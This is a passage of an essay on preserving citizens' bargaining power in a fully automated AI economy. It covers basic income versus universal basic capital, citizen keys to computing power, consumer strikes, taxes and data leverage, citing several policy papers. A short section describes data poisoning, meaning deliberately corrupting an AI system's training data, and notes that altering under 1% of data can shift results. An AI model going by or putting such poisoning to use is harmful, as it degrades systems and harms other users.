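The United States is far from the shareholder economy. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites estimates of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies.

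The same survey argues that, under full automation, a growing share of income would go to the owners of computers, robots and other physical machines, because software spreads almost instantly to any available hardware. It concludes that a government could lastingly reduce inequality either by giving people capital or by taxing capital to fund a basic income. The two policies could produce the same incomes, but people would have much more power if they owned the capital, because a government can cut a monthly payment more easily than it can confiscate everyone's shares.

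*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals by how much control of capital they give to citizens. A basic income gives them little, because they can influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate those companies. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, adds the state's votes as a shareholder, and the fund keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, citizens own shares themselves and can vote and collect dividends without going through the state.

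Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a public fund might control companies better than millions of scattered shareholders could. But it would not help citizens in a dispute with the government that ran it. The same would be true of the public fund Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. Citizens could direct such a fund's shareholder votes only by winning elections or persuading its managers.

Individual ownership can disappear quickly if people are free to sell. In 1992 Russia gave nearly 150 million citizens a voucher each to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply or handed them to funds that collapsed, and managers and a few rich investors soon controlled most of the valuable companies. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people who needed money might still sign away their votes or dividends in private.

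Courts and company law protect shareholders only as far as the government respects those institutions. In late 2010 Hungary's government told about 3 million people with private pension accounts to move their savings to the state or stop earning a state pension. About 97% of them moved their savings. They were investors in a European Union democracy, but they depended on the government for a pension they needed more than their accounts. Citizens who owned shares and relied on a basic income could face the same choice. They would be safer if they held some of their shares in foreign companies and in accounts abroad, where their own government could not easily seize them.

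### Keys to the computers

A law that protects shares is of little use if the government ignores it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for managing AI as a matter of national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that governments could share wealth and later withhold it. They suggest giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of computing power, so that only that person could activate it or lease it to others. They compare this to workers' power to withhold their labour.

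Their paper describes the idea in only a few sentences and does not explain how the keys would work. Presumably the chips would run only after receiving a coded signal from the key's owner. Suppose citizens in the basic-income economy held keys to half of all computing power and a fifth of them refused to activate their share. A tenth of all computing power would stop, and if output fell in proportion, the economy would lose 10 units. If the same people stopped buying instead, they would free 4 units for the government.

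The real loss would probably be less than 10 units, because companies would give up their least valuable uses of computing power first. Key-holders would also be tempted to break the strike, because scarcity would raise the price of computing power and those who kept leasing theirs would earn more. In ordinary times, many people would probably sign long leases with a few large brokers, who would then decide whether the machines ran.

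The locks in the chips would protect people only until the government found a way round them. It could order the manufacturer to supply a bypass, threaten people until they activated their share, or build new computers without locks. If total computing power doubled every year and none of the new chips had locks, the share under citizens' control would fall from a half to about 6% in three years. A law could require locks on all new chips, but citizens would then depend on the law again. Replacing the chips would take time, though, and a strike could still do damage in the meantime.

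Trammell and Ho describe a more extreme version, in which each citizen receives a device that can redirect, shut down or destroy particular machines. They include it mainly to illustrate what direct control would mean, and they acknowledge the immense risks. Protesters who shut down the machines that ran hospitals or water supplies would endanger themselves. A foreign enemy who stole enough of the devices could deliberately endanger citizens in the same way.

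### Payments and taxes fixed by law

Perhaps people would not need such drastic protection. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every rich country makes large payments to people whose work has little economic value, including the old, the disabled and the very poor. Each taxpayer keeps paying because the others support a legal system that punishes anyone who stops. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would prevent such an arrangement from lasting indefinitely.

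This is a good reason not to assume governments would abandon people as soon as machines replaced them. But the retired have advantages that citizens of an automated economy might lack. They have worked and paid taxes for decades, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too. The owners of an automated economy would not expect to need a basic income, so they would have less reason to defend it. Votes could make up for this, as long as elections still decided who governed.

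A legal right to payments can be weaker than it looks. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state's constitution protects the money in the fund, but an ordinary law sets the dividend. During a budget crisis in 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,100. Alaska's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature and the governor could decide each year how much to pay, regardless of the law's formula. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, but legislators have usually approved less.

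Alaskans lost part of their income even though the payment was popular and they had working courts and free elections. A constitutional right to a fixed share of national income would be harder to cut. It would also help consumer strikers, because the government could not lawfully starve them into giving up. But it would not make their strike costly to a government that taxed only computing power.

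Combining a protected basic income with a consumption tax would not give citizens bargaining power. If the government paid people 20 units and took a third of what they spent, it would only be getting back some of its own money. If people then withheld 4 units of spending, they would cost the government 1.3 units of tax but leave goods worth 2.7 units available for other uses. A consumption tax makes the government depend on citizens only if they have money from another source.

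The consumption tax would also need protection, because a government could escape a strike by taxing something else. A constitution could ban other taxes, but that would leave the government short of money in an emergency and give it a good excuse to repeal the ban. Without a ban, the tax would last only while politicians preferred it to the alternatives.

Governments might have economic reasons to prefer a consumption tax. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, describes International Monetary Fund research that modelled a 15% tax on income from capital in the UK. In the model, the tax reduced inequality but cost households more than twice as much income as it raised in revenue. That estimate is for an economy that still uses human workers, and the cost could be quite different without them. AI companies might also lobby for a consumption tax so that they pay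 less themselves. Such a tax would leave the government more exposed to a consumer strike.

### Withholding data or attention

People also give technology companies information, often without noticing. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) examines how the public could use this to influence those companies. In a data strike, people delete their data or stop supplying it. They can also give it to a competitor, or supply false data to make a system less accurate, which computer scientists call data poisoning.

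A data strike by a few users does little damage because each additional person's data improves a system less than the last. Vincent and colleagues report that about 20% of a system's users could give a competitor around 80% of its best possible performance. By the same arithmetic, a company that lost the data of 80% of its users could still perform about 80% as well as before. The strikers would also suffer first, since a film service without data on their tastes would give them worse recommendations than other users get. People who want to punish a large company may therefore do better to give their data to a small rival.

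Data poisoning can work with far fewer people. In one experiment, altering less than 1% of the training data meaningfully changed a system's results. But companies work hard to detect false data, and if they find and delete it, the campaign has achieved no more than a data strike would have. Poisoning may also be illegal, and it can harm other users.

Deleting data does not remove what an AI system has already learned from it. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition systems it had trained on them. Without such an order, a company can delete the photos and keep using the systems trained on them.

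Writers, researchers and other people who produce information could bargain as a group. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want them to pool their work in organisations that negotiate with AI companies over its use. Such groups would need to stop companies from training on the same material without permission, which is difficult because copies cost almost nothing and copyright may not prevent such training. The groups could also break competition law, which often treats sellers who agree on terms as an illegal cartel. Vincent, Prewitt and Li ask regulators to state that this kind of bargaining is allowed.

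Data leverage therefore depends on privacy, copyright and competition law, all of which a government could change. The government could also collect much of the information itself, with cameras and records that people cannot avoid. People also cannot take back data that others have already copied, so even a complete data strike would withhold only new data.

Full automation would weaken data leverage further. If production still needed people to supply information, that would be a kind of work, and the economy would not be fully automated. Companies that sold to the public would still want to know what people liked, but companies that made chips for other automated companies would not.

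A government would find it harder to take people's attention from them, but that attention might not be worth much. Advertisers pay for it because they hope to sell something, so if viewers had a tenth as much money to spend, reaching them would be worth only about a tenth as much to advertisers. But politicians would still need people to listen to them as long as they had to win votes.
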